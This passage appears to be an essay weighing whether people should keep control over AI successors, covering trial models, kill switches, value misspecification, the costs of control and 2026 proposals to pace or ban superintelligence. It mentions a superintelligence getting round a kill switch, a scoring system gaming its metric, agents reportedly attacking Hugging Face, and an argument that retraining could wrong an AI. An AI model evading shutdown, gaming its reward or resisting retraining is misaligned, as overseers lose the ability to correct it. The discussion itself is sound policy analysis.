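The same reasoning applies to a successor that we expect to be good. Suppose we are 90% sure that it is. Let a future under a good successor be worth 100 points, a future in which humans stay in charge 60, and a future under a bad successor 0. Handing over power irrevocably today is worth 90 points on average. Suppose we could first hold a trial that subtracts one point but exposes half of all bad successors in time for us to keep control. That would raise the average to about 92 points, so the trial is worthwhile. We would have to be about 97% sure of the successor before it made sense to skip the trial.

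The benefit comes from learning something and being able to act on it. A trial that revealed nothing would only waste a point. In a more elaborate version of Bostrom's model, researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer. The best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than choose a date in advance. He warns that this works only if the people in charge are willing to change their minds in response to the results. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system, but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

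People may also become unable to correct AIs or take power back from them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls a kill switch a comfort "only while machines remain fallible", since a true superintelligence might get round it. In that case, people should correct AIs while they still can, and avoid giving them more power in one step than people could take back.

Giving a machine good values would reduce the need to correct it later, but it is hard to get them right in one attempt. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores a kitchen higher for serving more meals and for having more satisfied customers. If satisfying customers takes too much effort compared with serving extra meals, the system scores highest by serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. The paper finds that catastrophes remain possible even in simple models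 where researchers can enforce strong guarantees about a system's values. Such simple models can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they suggest that people who rely on a machine's good values would be wise to keep some ability to correct mistakes.

People can also make irreversible mistakes by waiting, so keeping options open includes being able to go ahead. Someone who dies of cancer during a trial doesn't get another chance. A temporary delay might also never end. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If healthy people in their forties always make the decision, they may always find it sensible to wait.

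### What control would cost

One drawback of controlling successors is stalled progress, as in Hanson's example of the ancient Greeks. Anyone who could control later generations' values would have to judge changes before seeing how they worked out, and would probably forbid some good ones along with the bad.

Control over successors would preserve mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Human rulers have always died, and their heirs have often abandoned their policies, but an obedient superintelligence might carry out its founders' instructions for a thousand years. This is a strong reason to reject any attempt to direct everything, even by people whose values seem excellent.

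Whoever controlled a superintelligence would also have control over other people. Kokotajlo fears that if alignment works as an AI's owners intend, it could concentrate power in their hands. Governments could also gain power this way. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States race to stay ahead, partly so that it could later use some of its lead to work on safety. He feared that a superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls that fear reasonable but points out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

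A pause can also concentrate power. Bostrom warns that governments might exempt military projects, which would move the research to places with less public oversight, or build an enforcement apparatus that made the world more totalitarian. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might also advance more suddenly afterward. He thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead, so such a pause would now be short.

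Control might also wrong the AIs themselves. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told a 2023 conference that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. Sutton had in mind systems that might be more fittingly regarded as citizens, rather than systems like self-driving cars.

Controlling AIs can wrong them only if they have interests, and nobody knows whether they do or will. If they do, directing everything they do would look very much like slavery. But citizens accept some control. The police can stop a man from breaking into a house without owning him or deciding what he does for a living. Switching off an AI might also wrong it less than killing wrongs a person, if the company kept a copy it could run again. Retraining it could be worse than switching it off, because that might permanently change what it cares about. So an AI's possible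 interests are a reason to use the gentlest control that would prevent serious harm, and to loosen it as evidence of good conduct accumulates.

### What people are asking for

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally. But he now wants safety research to have time to catch up with what AI systems can do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he changed his mind because AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

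Amodei wants companies to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then to agree on safety standards and limits with other companies in democratic countries, and eventually to coordinate worldwide. He doesn't want them to stop training models. Altman agreed that the pace needs controlling. Donald Trump didn't, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". In November Amodei followed up with principles for legislation, which he described as a minimum. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate", and that by racing towards superintelligence the company encourages others to race as well.

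Some politicians want to preserve the ability to correct AIs. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, Republicans and Democrats in the United States sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would require companies to remain able to shut down their increasingly independent systems. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the British government has rejected the idea of a kill switch.

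Others want to prevent superintelligence altogether. The American bill from Sanders and Casar would ban it permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version's pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

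The ban might cover AI that is only as capable as a person, because Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A British bill introduced by the MP Alex Sobel instead defines superintelligence by the threat it poses. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would ban systems that could seriously damage the country's security because they are able to neutralise or get round human authorities. This definition is closer to what people fear, but regulators might find it hard to prove that a system has this ability before the system uses it.

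The British bill came from ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, Miotti argues that slowing down would not reduce the danger at all, and that only a worldwide ban on superintelligence would. He would leave other AI development alone. The first claim is true only if researchers would learn nothing useful in the extra time, and Amodei denies that. So their disagreement seems to be partly about how quickly safety research can progress. In Bostrom's model, it is also best never to launch if the risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it.

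Neither ban looks likely to pass soon. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government doesn't think a ban is the right approach. In the United States, Republicans control Congress, and both versions of Sanders's bill went to committees. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to revive the bill when a new Congress meets in January, while OpenAI would prefer to raise limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve.

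A later Congress could repeal even a permanent national ban, so people could still choose to create a successor after a public debate and a vote. An international ban would be harder to undo, since many countries would have to agree. But without one, a company or government elsewhere could build a superintelligence and make the choice for everyone.
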